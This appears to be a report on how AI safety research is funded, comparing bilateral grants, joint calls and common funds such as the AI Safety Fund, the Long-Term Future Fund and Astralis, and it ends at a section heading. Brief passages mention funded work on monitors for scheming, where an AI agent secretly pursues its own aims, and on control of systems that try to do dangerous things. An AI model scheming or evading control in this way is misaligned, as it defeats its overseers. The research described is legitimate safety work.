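# Pooled and bilateral funding of AI safety research

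## How several funders can pay for one field

AI safety research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems behave as people intend, how to check that they do, and how to limit the harm when they do not. Researchers work on it at universities, non-profit institutes and AI companies, or independently. AI companies pay for their own safety teams. Other researchers depend largely on grants from a few large philanthropic foundations, a larger number of small ones, several governments and some of the same AI companies.

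No central body divides the research problems among these funders. A foundation can pick its grantees alone, and many do. It can also give its money to a fund that several donors share, or keep the money and share only the work of reading applications. The choice affects how long researchers wait for an answer, whether two funders accidentally pay for the same work, and whether a problem gets no money because each funder thought the other had covered it.

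### Who holds the money, who chooses and who can leave

Six arrangements account for nearly all the cases, and three questions are enough to tell them apart.

| Arrangement | Who holds the money | Who chooses | Who can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bilateral grant**: one funder gives directly to one grantee | The funder, until it pays | The funder alone | The funder, within its contract with the grantee |
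| **Co-funding**: two or more funders pay for the same grantee or project, by agreement or by chance | Each funder | Each funder for itself | Any funder; the grantee must then fill the gap |
| **Joint call**: several funders back one invitation for proposals | Each funder, or a central office | Usually a shared review, with each funder confirming its own awards | Any funder that has kept its money, until it signs an award |
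| **Shared allocation**: funders use the same applications, evaluations and bill-splitting rule | Each funder | Each funder, with advice from the same evaluators | Any funder, until it commits to a final list |
| **Common fund** (or pooled fund): several funders' money under one set of decisions | The fund | A manager or committee | Nobody, for money already paid in; a contributor can decline to pay again |
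| **Pooled procurement**: several buyers purchase a good or service together | The buyers, or an agent acting for them | The buyers or the agent, who pick a supplier | A buyer, until it signs up to an order |

Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors (2021) distinguishes a pooled fund, where participants pay into one pot, from a "strategic alignment network", whose members follow a common strategy but make their grants independently. *There are a range of ways to collaborate*, by the consultancy Bridgespan, describes a scale that runs from funders exchanging ideas while keeping every decision to one funder giving money to another, who regrants it with full authority. Regranting of this kind needs no new institution. In 2025 Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the field's largest funder, made a three-year grant of $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now also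 gives grants, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest kept by the grant platform Manifund. This is formally a bilateral grant, but BlueDot chooses who receives any money it regrants.

"Joint call" is the loosest of the six terms. In June 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced a call worth up to $10 million for research on the safety of many AI agents interacting. *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (Google DeepMind, 2026) names Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, the British government's research agency ARIA, and Google.org as partners. Schmidt Sciences runs the process, and applicants fill in one form instead of applying to each funder separately. Under the rules in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, one or more of the funders then pays for each project and may attach its own conditions.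 If Schmidt Sciences pays, overheads may not exceed 10% of the award, and it usually gives one year's money at a time, with no assurance of the next. Researchers therefore have to write their budgets before they know which funder's terms will apply.

European research agencies have long run such calls and have names for the variants. In a "virtual common pot", as described by ERA-LEARN, a European information service on research partnerships, each national agency directly pays the successful applicants in its own country. In a "real common pot", the agencies send their contributions to a central office, which pays the projects and monitors them. A known defect of the virtual pot is that one agency can run out of money before the others. Suppose agency A brings €2 million and agency B €4 million, and every project has one partner in each country, with each partner costing €1 million. After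 two projects, A has nothing left. B still has €2 million but cannot pay for A's half of the third-ranked project, so that project goes unfunded however good it is. The usual remedy is ERA-LEARN's *Mixed funding mode*, in which the European Union adds money that the agencies use mainly where one of them has run out partway down the ranking.

Under shared allocation, each funder also keeps its own money, but a rule divides the cost when several want to fund the same project. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grant rounds chiefly for the Estonian investor Jaan Tallinn, built the best-known system for doing this. For years the system served only one funder. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes twelve evaluators advising Tallinn alone, and a second funder, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, joined only in 2026.

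### How much money there is, and whose

Manifund gives the following sums for 1 November 2026. The four smallest entries appear here as one row.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M |
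| Lightcone Commons | 0 | $45M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M |
| BlueDot Impact, GTR AI Safety Fund, Manifund, Transformative AI Fund | about $7M | about $33M |
| **Sum of the rows** | **about $566M** | **about $1,852M** |

Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72% of the listed money in 2025 and about 54% in 2026. Economists often convert such shares into an "effective number" of funders by dividing one by the sum of the squared shares. By this measure, the money is as concentrated as if it came from 1.8 equal-sized funders in 2025 and 3.0 in 2026, although the list has thirteen names.

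These percentages are rough. Coefficient's $1 billion is its planned spending on all catastrophic risks, including engineered pandemics. If a fifth of it went to risks other than AI, Coefficient's share for 2026 would be 48%. Many of the other 2026 figures are estimates. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had published no list of its safety grants by 1 November, and its $250 million is an extrapolation from $130 million that it was finalising in June. Longview's $200 million comes from a recruitment page since taken down by Longview.

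The table counts some money twice. Coefficient's grant to BlueDot can appear again as BlueDot's own giving, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. Manifund judges that this double counting does not change the overall picture. The table omits government programmes, AI companies' spending on their own safety staff, and computing time that the chip maker NVIDIA has promised to British research over five years and values at $250 million.

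Counting organisations also hides some of the concentration in funding. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna supply most of Coefficient's money, and Moskovitz is paying $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. Different people therefore choose the grants in these two rows of the table, but much of the money comes from the same person.

### Why each funder would rather another paid

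A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its owner can keep others out. A public good, such as a stable climate, is neither. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies this concept to AI safety. A company bears the whole cost of its safety measures but gets only part of the benefit, so companies are tempted to leave the spending to others, and so are countries. A published method for detecting deception in a model fits the definition well, since any laboratory can use it without having paid for it.

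Blomquist and colleagues also note two complications for funders. The first is that some safety work makes AI systems more capable, which gives companies a private reason to pay for it. A philanthropist should therefore look first at work without that by-product, and the 2026 call on interacting agents includes a question about whether a market failure keeps commercial money away from a proposal. The second is what the economist Mancur Olson called a "privileged group", in which at least one actor gains enough from the good to provide it whatever the others do. Blomquist and colleagues have powerful states in mind, but a foundation with half the field's money is in a similar position. Both the foundation and smaller funders know that if it does not pay for certain things, nobody will.

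Unlike a company, a philanthropic funder wants the research for its own sake. It may still be tempted to wait, because if another foundation pays for the project, the research gets done and the first foundation keeps its money. The charity evaluator GiveWell described the resulting problem in *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014). Two donors, Alice and Bob, are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. Whoever learns of the other's plan has reason to give nothing, so neither has reason to be candid about their own plan.

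This hypothetical example shows how much value can be lost. A project needs $2 million, and funders A and B have $2 million each. Each values the finished project at 10, whoever pays for it. Each also has a favourite second project, which is worth 3 to that funder for every $1 million spent and nothing to the other. The pairs below give the value to A and then to B.

| | B pays in full | B holds back |
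|---|---|---|
| **A pays in full** | 10, 10 | 10, 16 |
| **A holds back** | 16, 10 | 6, 6 |

A does better to hold back if B is going to pay (16 against 10) and to pay if B is not (10 against 6). When neither knows the other's plan and both reason alike, the only stable outcome is for each to pay with a probability of 40%. Then nobody pays 36% of the time, and 16% of the time both pay and the grantee has twice what it can use. Both problems arise because neither funder knows what the other will do. On average, each funder gets a value of 10. If they had split the bill at $1 million each, both would have had the project and $1 million left over, worth 13 to each.

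GiveWell's solution is also for funders to split the cost, which works well for an all-or-nothing project. If funder A promises $1 million on condition that funder B adds the rest, B loses the project by holding back. Splitting the cost works less well when a project can use any amount, because each funder can give slightly less than its half and hope the other makes up the difference.

GiveWell faced a real case that year when a donor planned to give $1 million to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, a charity that treats parasitic worms. GiveWell thought the charity could use $6.3 million at most, and the donor thought $8.3 million. If GiveWell took account of the plan, it would direct other money elsewhere and the charity would end up with about $6.3 million. If the donor kept quiet until GiveWell had finished, the charity would have about $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target at the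 midpoint, $6.8 million, so that donors who disclosed their plans would not regret it. It also had Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, set its grants before the December giving season. Good Ventures expected to give slightly more than all GiveWell's individual donors together. If it had waited and topped every charity up to its target, the individuals' choices would not have changed how much each charity received.

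A pooled fund can have the same effect. In a second post that December, GiveWell imagined a donor, Barbara, who gives $10,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation. Later the charity reaches its limit and GiveWell sends the pooled money it holds to other charities, so Barbara's gift has in effect gone to them. GiveWell kept the right to reallocate and thought most donors would not mind, but it offered to raise a charity's limit by half the gift of any donor who wrote in to disagree. A foundation with its own view of which research matters probably would mind, which is one reason for it to prefer an arrangement in which it keeps control of its money.

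Michelle Hutchinson, a reader of the first post, objected that splitting the cost is only second best. If Alice and Bob have similar values, one of them could fund the first charity alone, and both could then decide together where the other's money should go. This would save a transaction, and their joint second choice might be better than one either would make alone. The argument is close to the case for a common fund.

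### What a pool adds when its members would have given anyway

Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) worked out the general theory in *On the private provision of public goods*. In the simplest version, funder *i* splits a budget *w*<sub>i</sub> between spending *x*<sub>i</sub> on its own purposes (for a foundation, its other causes) and giving *g*<sub>i</sub> to the public good. The funder cares about *x*<sub>i</sub> and the total *G* of everyone's gifts, and takes the others' gifts as fixed. Under weak assumptions, exactly one set of gifts is stable.

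Suppose two funders have $10 million each, and each values an outcome at *x* times *G*, where *x* is the money it keeps and *G* is the total given by both. Each gives until its remaining money equals the total gift, so each gives $3.33 million and keeps $6.67 million, and the research gets $6.67 million. Both would be better off if each gave $5 million, for a total of $10 million. They give less than this because each considers only how much it values the effect of its own gift, and ignores how much the other funder values it.

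If $2 million now moves from the first funder to the second, the first cuts its gift to $1.33 million, the second raises its gift to $5.33 million, and the total stays at $6.67 million. In general, shifting money among funders who already give leaves the total unchanged, as long as none of them loses more than it was giving. This is called the neutrality result. In their paper *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020) prove a version with many private goods and review later economists' work on the result.

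If our first funder pays $2 million into a common fund for the same research, it will cut its direct grants by $2 million, and the field will gain nothing. In this model, a pool raises the total only if it changes what its members are willing to give or draws in people who were giving nothing. Matching is one way to change what members are willing to give. Faias and colleagues report Hal Varian's later finding that two contributors can both gain if each subsidises the other's gifts, and that with the right subsidies they reach an efficient total. Tallinn has used a device of this kind for a prize for safety inspections between AI laboratories, promising at least $5 million outright and another $5 million that depends on what other funders add.

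Faias and colleagues also cite James Andreoni's result that among a large number of potential givers, only the richest gives. The AI safety field has one giver far richer than the rest, yet a dozen others also give. This is most likely because they would spend their money on different research from Coefficient, so they don't regard its dollars as a substitute for their own. Neutrality also weakens when funders cannot see one another's budgets. Barbieri and Malueg show that an outside grant can then displace private gifts by less than its own amount, exactly that amount, or more. The 1986 result is therefore best read as a warning against assuming that a common fund brings in new money just because it is large. Testing that assumption would require knowing what the fund's contributors would otherwise have done with their money.

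### What a second attempt buys

The usual complaint about uncoordinated giving is duplication, where two funders unintentionally pay for the same work. In the simplest case, both cover the same salary in the same budget, and the second payment buys nothing. More often, they fund two teams working on the same problem, so the second payment still has some value.

Suppose two teams work independently on the same problem, and each has a 30% chance of solving it. The probability that both fail is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the probability that at least one succeeds is 51%. Funding the second team therefore adds 21 percentage points to the chance of a solution. The same money would add 30 points to the chance of solving a different problem of equal importance and difficulty. A third such team on the first problem would add just under 15.

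The second attempt is still worth funding over the alternative in several situations. One is when its problem is at least 1.43 times as important, since 0.21 times its value must exceed 0.30 times the value of the other. Another is when the alternative has less than a 21% chance of success. The gain from a second attempt also depends on its method. If the two teams share an approach, they tend to fail together, and with a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the second adds only 10.5 percentage points. A team whose method works only where the first team's fails would add the full 30.

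Deliberate replication tests whether an apparent success is real. Suppose 30% of proposed safety techniques work, and studies give favourable results for 90% of those that work and 20% of those that don't. A technique then has a 66% chance of working after one favourable study and a 90% chance after two independent ones. When a company is about to rely on a technique, the second study may be worth more than any new project.

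Chance overlap is also less wasteful than it looks. Suppose ten funders each pick one of ten equally important problems at random. On average, 3.5 of the problems get no money. But if each attempt has a 30% chance of success, the funders can expect to solve 2.6 problems, only about an eighth fewer than the 3.0 they would expect if they had spread out perfectly. Real funders do not choose at random, and the loss is larger if they all favour the same fashionable topics. They could avoid it without pooling their money if they told one another truthfully what they plan to fund, though the giver's dilemma explains why such honesty is hard to get.

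### What to ask of each arrangement

**Speed** is the easiest thing to compare, but the comparison can be unfair because grant sizes differ. BlueDot takes five days on average to decide on grants of up to $20,000. Coefficient promises answers to its open calls within three months, and some of those grants are far larger. The multi-agent call closed in early August 2026, and no awards had been announced by 1 November.

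**Transaction costs**, the time and money that go into applying, evaluating, contracting and reporting, fall largely on people who receive nothing. A 2026 round by grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, received 581 applications for $1 million and funded 33. If each application took five hours, applicants spent about 2,900 hours, or a year and a half of one person's work. One form for several funders reduces this work. Funders also need time to agree with each other. A practitioner in Candid's *Types of Advocacy Collaboratives* finds aligned funding easier than pooled funding because it needs less staff and less buy-in.

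Grantees may need to be independent of the companies they study, so Astralis, which runs a common fund with more than a dozen donors, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Funders can also judge proposals independently of one another. If five funders each have a 20% chance of backing an odd but good proposal, its author has a 67% chance of finding at least one backer, compared with 20% from a single committee. Bad proposals also benefit. If each funder has only a 5% chance of backing one, it still has a 23% chance of being funded.

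**Coverage**, the share of important research problems that get substantial funding, depends on whose list of problems one uses. A count of overlapping grants is not enough to measure **duplication**, because it includes both accidental overlap and intended replication.

Pooled and bilateral funding also differ in what happens when a funder leaves. Candid's practitioner describes a collaborative that lost a valued member after raising its minimum contribution from $100,000 to $250,000 a year, which that funder could not pay. If one of five equal contributors leaves a common fund, the manager can cut every grant by a fifth or drop the weakest projects, whereas a bilateral funder's grantees lose everything it was paying them when it leaves. The other funders may not find out until those grantees ask them for money.

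## The AI Safety Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund: common funds run by a manager

A common fund can lose its manager as well as its donors, and two of the older funds in AI safety have lost their managers. In 2025 the non-profit that managed the AI Safety Fund ran out of money for its own operations. In 2026 the committee in charge of the Long-Term Future Fund decided to stop. Over the same period two other common funds, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Astralis, grew quickly.

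### Eight donors and one manager

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 as an industry body for the safety of the most capable ("frontier") AI models. On 25 October that year they launched the AI Safety Fund with four philanthropic donors: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Jaan Tallinn. The Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* reports that the eight funders together committed over $10 million. The Forum did not say how much each committed.

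Earlier in 2023, the companies had promised the White House that they would help outsiders find and report flaws in their systems, and the Forum called the fund an important part of keeping that promise. Most of the money was to go to new ways of evaluating models and to red teaming, in which testers attack a model to see what harm they can make it cause.

Meridian Institute, an American non-profit that organised collaborations on subjects such as climate and disaster resilience, administered the AI Safety Fund. An advisory committee of outside experts, AI company experts and experienced grantmakers supported it, so Meridian was never wholly separate from the donors. In *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023), Meridian promised to draw on the member companies' technical expertise.

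The first grants came in April 2024. Meridian invited the grantees instead of holding an open call, and the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* limited their research to models already in use. Twelve recipients shared $4 million. One of them, SecureBio, built the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions with original micrographs and photographs that measures how well a model can help someone troubleshoot a virus experiment. Another, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts covering the steps towards a bacterial weapon.

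Tests like these are good candidates for shared funding because every company with a frontier model needs them, and no company gains much by paying for one alone. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* reported in June 2025 that SecureBio's test was available to companies' safety teams, regulators and academics. The bacterial prompts were still awaiting a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous.

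### Ten months for an answer

Meridian ran the second round as open calls. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), a request for proposals on biosecurity, offered $350,000 to $600,000 for projects lasting up to a year. A call on cybersecurity had the same terms, and Meridian aimed to fund eight to ten projects across the two. It then added a third call, the AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) and ways to authenticate synthetic media, with a limit of $500,000 per project.

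| Date | Event | Days since the first deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | Biosecurity and cybersecurity calls close | 0 |
| 31 January 2025 | AI agents call closes | 11 |
| 12 May 2025 | Meridian announces that it will close | 112 |
| 31 August 2025 | Meridian has closed fully | 223 |
| November 2025 | The Forum awards the grants | 285 to 314 |
| 11 December 2025 | The Forum announces the grantees | 325 |

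Successful applicants waited nine to ten months for an award, and the list became public after almost eleven. Since no project could last more than a year, some teams waited nearly as long as their research would take. The rule about models already in use made the delay a bigger problem, because companies could replace the models named in a proposal before the work began.

Meridian's closure explains only part of this. Meridian closed 16 weeks after the first deadline, which was already longer than the three months within which Coefficient Giving promises an answer. The Forum then needed about six more months to take over the fund and make the awards.

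The AI Safety Fund chose 11 projects from over 100 proposals and awarded them more than $5 million in total, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Grants averaged about $475,000. Apollo Research is building monitors that look for scheming, in which an AI agent secretly pursues its own aims. The California Institute of Technology is working on detecting proteins designed to mimic dangerous ones. Morgan State University is comparing how people perform in cybersecurity operations with and without AI tools. SecureBio and Nemesys each won a second grant. The Forum lists synthetic content among the risks the round addresses, but none of the 11 project titles mentions watermarks or any other way to authenticate media.

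A common fund could save applicants a lot of time. If a proposal took 40 hours to write, 100 proposals took 4,000 hours. If the eight donors had run separate calls and each team had written a new proposal for each of three donors, the total would have been 12,000 hours. Meridian also offered to share strong applications with philanthropists outside the pool if the applicants agreed.

### The donors' own association takes over

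Meridian's troubles had little to do with AI. It was a consultancy that worked in many fields, and it blamed a shrinking flow of projects and the funding climate for American non-profits (Meridian Institute, 2025). It laid off most of its staff and looked for other organizations to take over its projects. The Frontier Model Forum took over the AI Safety Fund.

The Forum belongs to its member companies. Siviq, a database of American tax filings, lists it under section 501(c)(6), the tax category for trade associations. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) names six board members, one each from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Four of these companies (counting DeepMind as part of Google) contributed to the fund. Grantees test the companies' models, and the Forum, which the companies govern, now manages the grants.

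Applicants had written their proposals under a different arrangement. All three calls stated that the fund was independent of its funders and that critical views of the funders would not disqualify a proposal. An early version of the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* web page also described Meridian's administration as independent. The current version describes the research as independent and the Forum as the manager.

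The AI Safety Fund justified the move on its website by saying that the Forum is close to the leading developers and can direct research money towards safety priorities as they emerge. This argument has some merit. Companies see dangerous abilities in their models before outsiders do, and since March 2025 the Forum's members have had an agreement to tell each other about vulnerabilities and threats. A manager with that knowledge can avoid paying for a test that every company has already built, and can make it more likely that somebody uses the results of the research it funds.

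Closeness to the companies is also the main objection to the fund. Their interests can influence the research even if no board member vetoes a proposal. The manager chooses the topics for each call for proposals, and a team that hopes for a second grant may prefer a question whose answer won't embarrass the funders. Pooling money from rivals gives some protection, since Microsoft has little reason to hide a flaw in a Google model, but it gives none where the companies' interests coincide, as they might over a study showing that all their safeguards fail in the same way and that governments should step in.

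The 2025 grants are weak evidence in either direction. Apollo's project on scheming and FAR.AI's on the gap between models' safety and what adversaries can do could both produce results that the companies dislike. But the roughly 90 rejected proposals are not public. The Forum described its review as rigorous without naming the reviewers, and it has not said whether Meridian chose the grants before closing.

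The Forum uses outside reviewers for a laboratory study it is co-funding with Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit. The study compares novices who have AI help with novices who have only the internet. Experts in biosafety and national security review the findings before publication, and the release date depends on their review. A similar panel that made the final decisions on grants would address much of the objection to the Forum's role.

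### What remains in the AI Safety Fund

The Forum puts the fund's size at $12 million in its annual report. After the first round ($4 million) and the second ($5.2 million), $2.8 million remains before administrative costs. But the Forum's executive director writes in the same report that the Forum and the fund have allocated more than $10 million, which would leave less than $2 million if all of it came from the fund. The Forum intends to spend the rest on narrow projects that remove urgent obstacles to safety research.

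The AI Safety Fund's donors have announced no new contributions. Manifund found no grants or news from the fund in 2026 up to 1 November and judged that it was winding down. Some of the donors still pay for outside research through other channels. In February 2026 OpenAI promised £5.6 million (roughly $7.5 million) to the British-led Alignment Project and Microsoft pledged an unstated sum, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI's contribution alone is bigger than the AI Safety Fund's whole second round.

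We can only guess why they did not refill the older fund. A slow second round and a change of manager would have made it hard to recommend. A donor may also get more attention for joining a new programme than for adding money to an old one. If this is common, shared funds will tend to raise money well once and then shrink, however useful their grants are.

### The Long-Term Future Fund: small grants from a part-time committee

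The Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017 at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes using evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Individuals gave to the fund, and a committee of managers chose the grants. It could fund anything that might improve the long-run future, but in later years most of the money went to work on AI risk.

By the time it closed, the fund had made over 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, the Centre's grantmaking programme. The average grant was about $42,000, less than a tenth of the AI Safety Fund's average in 2025. Many grants supported a single researcher or the first months of a new organisation.

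At this size, pooling saves a lot of work. Suppose 42 people each have $1,000 to give, and checking whether a $42,000 project is worth funding takes ten hours. One manager can do the check for all of them. Separate checks would take 420 hours in total, and most donors would probably give to a well-known organisation instead. EA Funds makes much the same argument and adds that a fund hears of small projects that individuals never come across. It concedes that well-connected donors who know the field may find better opportunities on their own.

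Until 2024 the fund gave away $5–6 million a year in 100 to 200 grants. In 2025 it made only 20 grants, worth about $1.2 million. A lack of money does not seem to have caused the drop, because the fund still held about $3.7 million when it closed in August 2026, enough for three years at the 2025 rate.

One of the managers gave their reasons in a post, *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), but warned that the others might not agree with every point. Some of the reasons concern changes in the field. When the fund started, few others made grants for AI safety. Now several organisations give large numbers of small grants, and new funders regularly come to the managers for advice.

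Other reasons concern the managers. Their model relied on people who spent most of their time running organisations or doing research and only a little on grants. The author thinks such people notice neglected ideas better than full-time grantmakers, who rarely do the work they fund and find it hard to change course. But part-time managers always have other things to do. One of them, Oliver Habryka, had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform that lets several funders share evaluations.

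There was also friction with the Centre, the charity that housed the fund. The grants that most excited the author were often legally awkward for the Centre, such as payments to individuals or companies, or support for work close to policy, and some put its reputation at risk. Over time, the author began to rule out proposals based on what the Centre could handle. The author calls the Centre's caution reasonable and says that leaving was a matter of preference.

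This problem is specific to common funds. A private donor can often give $30,000 to an unusual researcher and bear any embarrassment alone. When a fund inside a larger charity makes the same grant, it exposes every other project there to that embarrassment, so the charity has good reason to be careful even when the fund's donors would accept the risk. The fund therefore had trouble making the odd, early grants it was created to make.

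### Who decides what happens to the money

The managers chose to close the fund instead of passing its name to a new team. They reasoned that donors had trusted particular people and that newcomers should earn their own reputation. About $2.8 million was to go to existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons. The managers also sent most of their open applications there. Another $0.9 million would start a successor fund.

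The donors had no formal part in this decision. They were in the position of Barbara, the hypothetical donor in GiveWell's example whose money ends up with a charity she did not pick. The managers tried to stay close to the original arrangement by keeping the final say over three-quarters of the balance. Still, Habryka helped to manage the old fund and runs the platform that received much of its money. Lightcone waived its 5% fee on the transfer to avoid the appearance of a conflict. A reader of the post replied that fees were the smaller part of the problem, because in such a small field many grants would go to friends and former colleagues of the people choosing them. The reader thought this was inevitable, and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it.

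The closure also affected the Risks and Resilience Fund, which is run by Giving What We Can, an organisation that advises donors. Since 2023 the fund had relied on two grantmakers, the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund, and both are closing. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements and found only one ready for evaluation, a fund for nuclear weapons policy. Some or all of the money given from October 2026 will therefore be held until after further evaluations in early 2027. A gift made in September could still pass through Giving What We Can, the Long-Term Future Fund and Lightcone Commons before it reached a researcher. Each step saves the donor some work but makes it harder to see who chose the project.

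### The Transformative AI Fund

Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at Astralis, runs the successor fund full-time. Caleb Parikh, who led the old fund, advises the new one. Its grants will usually be below $150,000 and rarely above $300,000. EA Funds expects far more money to reach the field soon and argues that the field will then be short of organisations able to use it. A first grant of $25,000 can determine whether someone tries to start one, but many large funders do not make grants that small.

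Lundin's fund takes applications from anyone at any time. The old fund did too, and this was its hardest feature to find elsewhere. The new fund started with about $1 million, enough for six or seven grants at the usual ceiling, so its head will have to divide time between fundraising and grantmaking. EA Funds declined to promise a response time at launch. The fund now states six to eight weeks, but warns on the application form that answers are taking longer than usual.

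EA Funds has promised quarterly reports, the first before the end of 2026, and asks donors to judge the fund by them. They would be a clear improvement, since the last narrative report on the Long-Term Future Fund's grants covered the period to March 2024. The Long-Term Future Fund's public database also omits about 123 of 823 grants, worth $4.9 million. As of 1 November, Manifund had found no public record of any grant by the new fund.

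A new fund also adds less new judgement when it shares evaluators with existing funds. Lundin, Parikh and Habryka were all confirmed as evaluators for Lightcone Commons. An applicant rejected by one of these bodies can apply to another, but some of the same people may evaluate the application there, which makes the second attempt less independent of the first.

### Two common funds that grew

JueYan Zhang, a former BlackRock portfolio manager, founded the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2023 to fill urgent gaps. It pools money from several donors and has about one full-time worker. By its own account, it has raised over $30 million and made more than 150 grants. Manifund estimates that the fund's giving will more than double in 2026.

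The fund is lean partly because it skips work that takes other funds time. It has no open application or formal way to donate, and its website was still only a "Coming Soon" page in November 2026. Researchers who want its money can post a proposal on Manifund and hope that Zhang notices. Manifund estimates the fund's total giving at $47 million but can match only 9% of that to particular grants. The fund's donors may know much more, but other funders do not, and they need this information to avoid paying for the same work.

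Astralis Foundation, based in Britain with a sister foundation in Sweden, has donors in several countries, none of them dominant. It does not accept money from major AI companies or their employees, or from governments and political parties active in AI policy. In its first 18 months it raised over $30 million and spent it on more than 15 grantees. By August 2026 it had raised over $60 million that year and planned to reach about $100 million by year-end.

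These rules address both weaknesses of the AI Safety Fund. Grantees need not worry about offending an AI company, and losing one donor would not empty the fund. But the rules may also exclude a lot of money. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers write that AI company employees will likely donate billions of dollars, which Astralis cannot accept. So far, Astralis has raised enough from other donors to outgrow the funds that accept such donations.

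Astralis Foundation usually finds its own grantees and does not take unsolicited requests. An exception is *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a funding call it runs with Macroscopic, a Swiss funder. The call is about how countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, whose AI industries are smaller than those of the United States and China, can help make AI safer. Astralis expects to award around $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million.

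The first application should take under an hour. Applicants can expect a reply within four weeks and a final decision within eight, so anyone who applied on the closing date, 23 October 2026, should have a decision by 18 December. If Astralis meets this schedule, it will have decided on a call about twice as large as the AI Safety Fund's second round in under a fifth of the time. Short first applications also spare teams with little chance of funding from writing a full proposal. However, the restrictions on donors may not cover partners, and Macroscopic also makes for-profit investments in the areas it supports.

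### Testing the common funds against each other

| Fund | Donors | Who chooses | Grants | State in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | Four AI companies and four philanthropic donors | Meridian, then the Forum | 23 awards in two rounds, $9.2M | No grants in 2026 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Individuals and other funds | Part-time committee | Over 820, just under $35M | Closed, spending its balance |
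| Transformative AI Fund | Long-Term Future Fund and new donors | Full-time head | None public | Raising money |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several | About one full-time worker | Over 150 | Growing |
| Astralis | More than a dozen | Staff of 12 | More than 15 grantees in its first 18 months | Growing |

Pooling alone does not guarantee savings in **staff time**, where a pool ought to save most. On Manifund's estimates for 2026, the Tactical Opportunities Fund gives about $40 million per full-time worker and Astralis, also a pool, about $8 million. Coefficient, a bilateral funder that mostly decides alone, falls between them at about $13 million. Grant size and whether a fund reads applications from strangers matter more than pooling. The Transformative AI Fund, which makes small grants and reads such applications, expects to give only about $4 million with its one full-time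 worker.

**Dependence on one administrator** delayed the AI Safety Fund but did not lose it any money, since the Forum paid out the second round. Suppose any administrator has a 5% chance of failing in a given year. If eight equal donors share one administrator, there is a 5% chance that everything stops. If they use eight separate administrators, the chance that at least one fails is 34%, but a single failure holds up only an eighth of the money. The average disruption is the same, but a common fund concentrates it in one bad year, when every applicant has to look elsewhere at once. The donors could have limited the damage by naming a second administrator in advance, preferably one they did not own.

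Pooling does not have to make decisions slow either. The AI Safety Fund took nine to ten months to decide, while Astralis promises decisions in eight weeks for a call backed by two organisations. Donors did not have to agree on each grant in either case. A failing administrator and a handover better explain the AI Safety Fund's delay.

Donors who have no vote on grants can still discipline a manager who does badly by declining to refill the fund. To do this, they need to know how the manager used the money they last gave. The two funds that attracted the most new money publish little about their grants, so their donors presumably rely on private reports or personal trust. Small donors have neither, so a fund that depends on them has to publish. Yet for grants made after March 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund offered them little beyond an incomplete database.

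## The Alignment Project: governments, companies and foundations behind one call

The UK AI Security Institute, a research body within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to support outside research. Three of the four AI companies that set up the AI Safety Fund also support the project. By February 2026 the Institute and fifteen partners had put together more than £27 million (about $36 million), which is three times the size of the AI Safety Fund but only 9% of what Coefficient Giving gave in 2025.

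The Alignment Project funds research on preventing harm from AI models, while the AI Safety Fund paid mostly for tests of what harm they can cause. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets applicants two problems: how to stop an AI system from doing dangerous things even if it tries to, and how to design systems that do not try to. Researchers usually call the first problem control and the second alignment.

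### Who joined and what they brought

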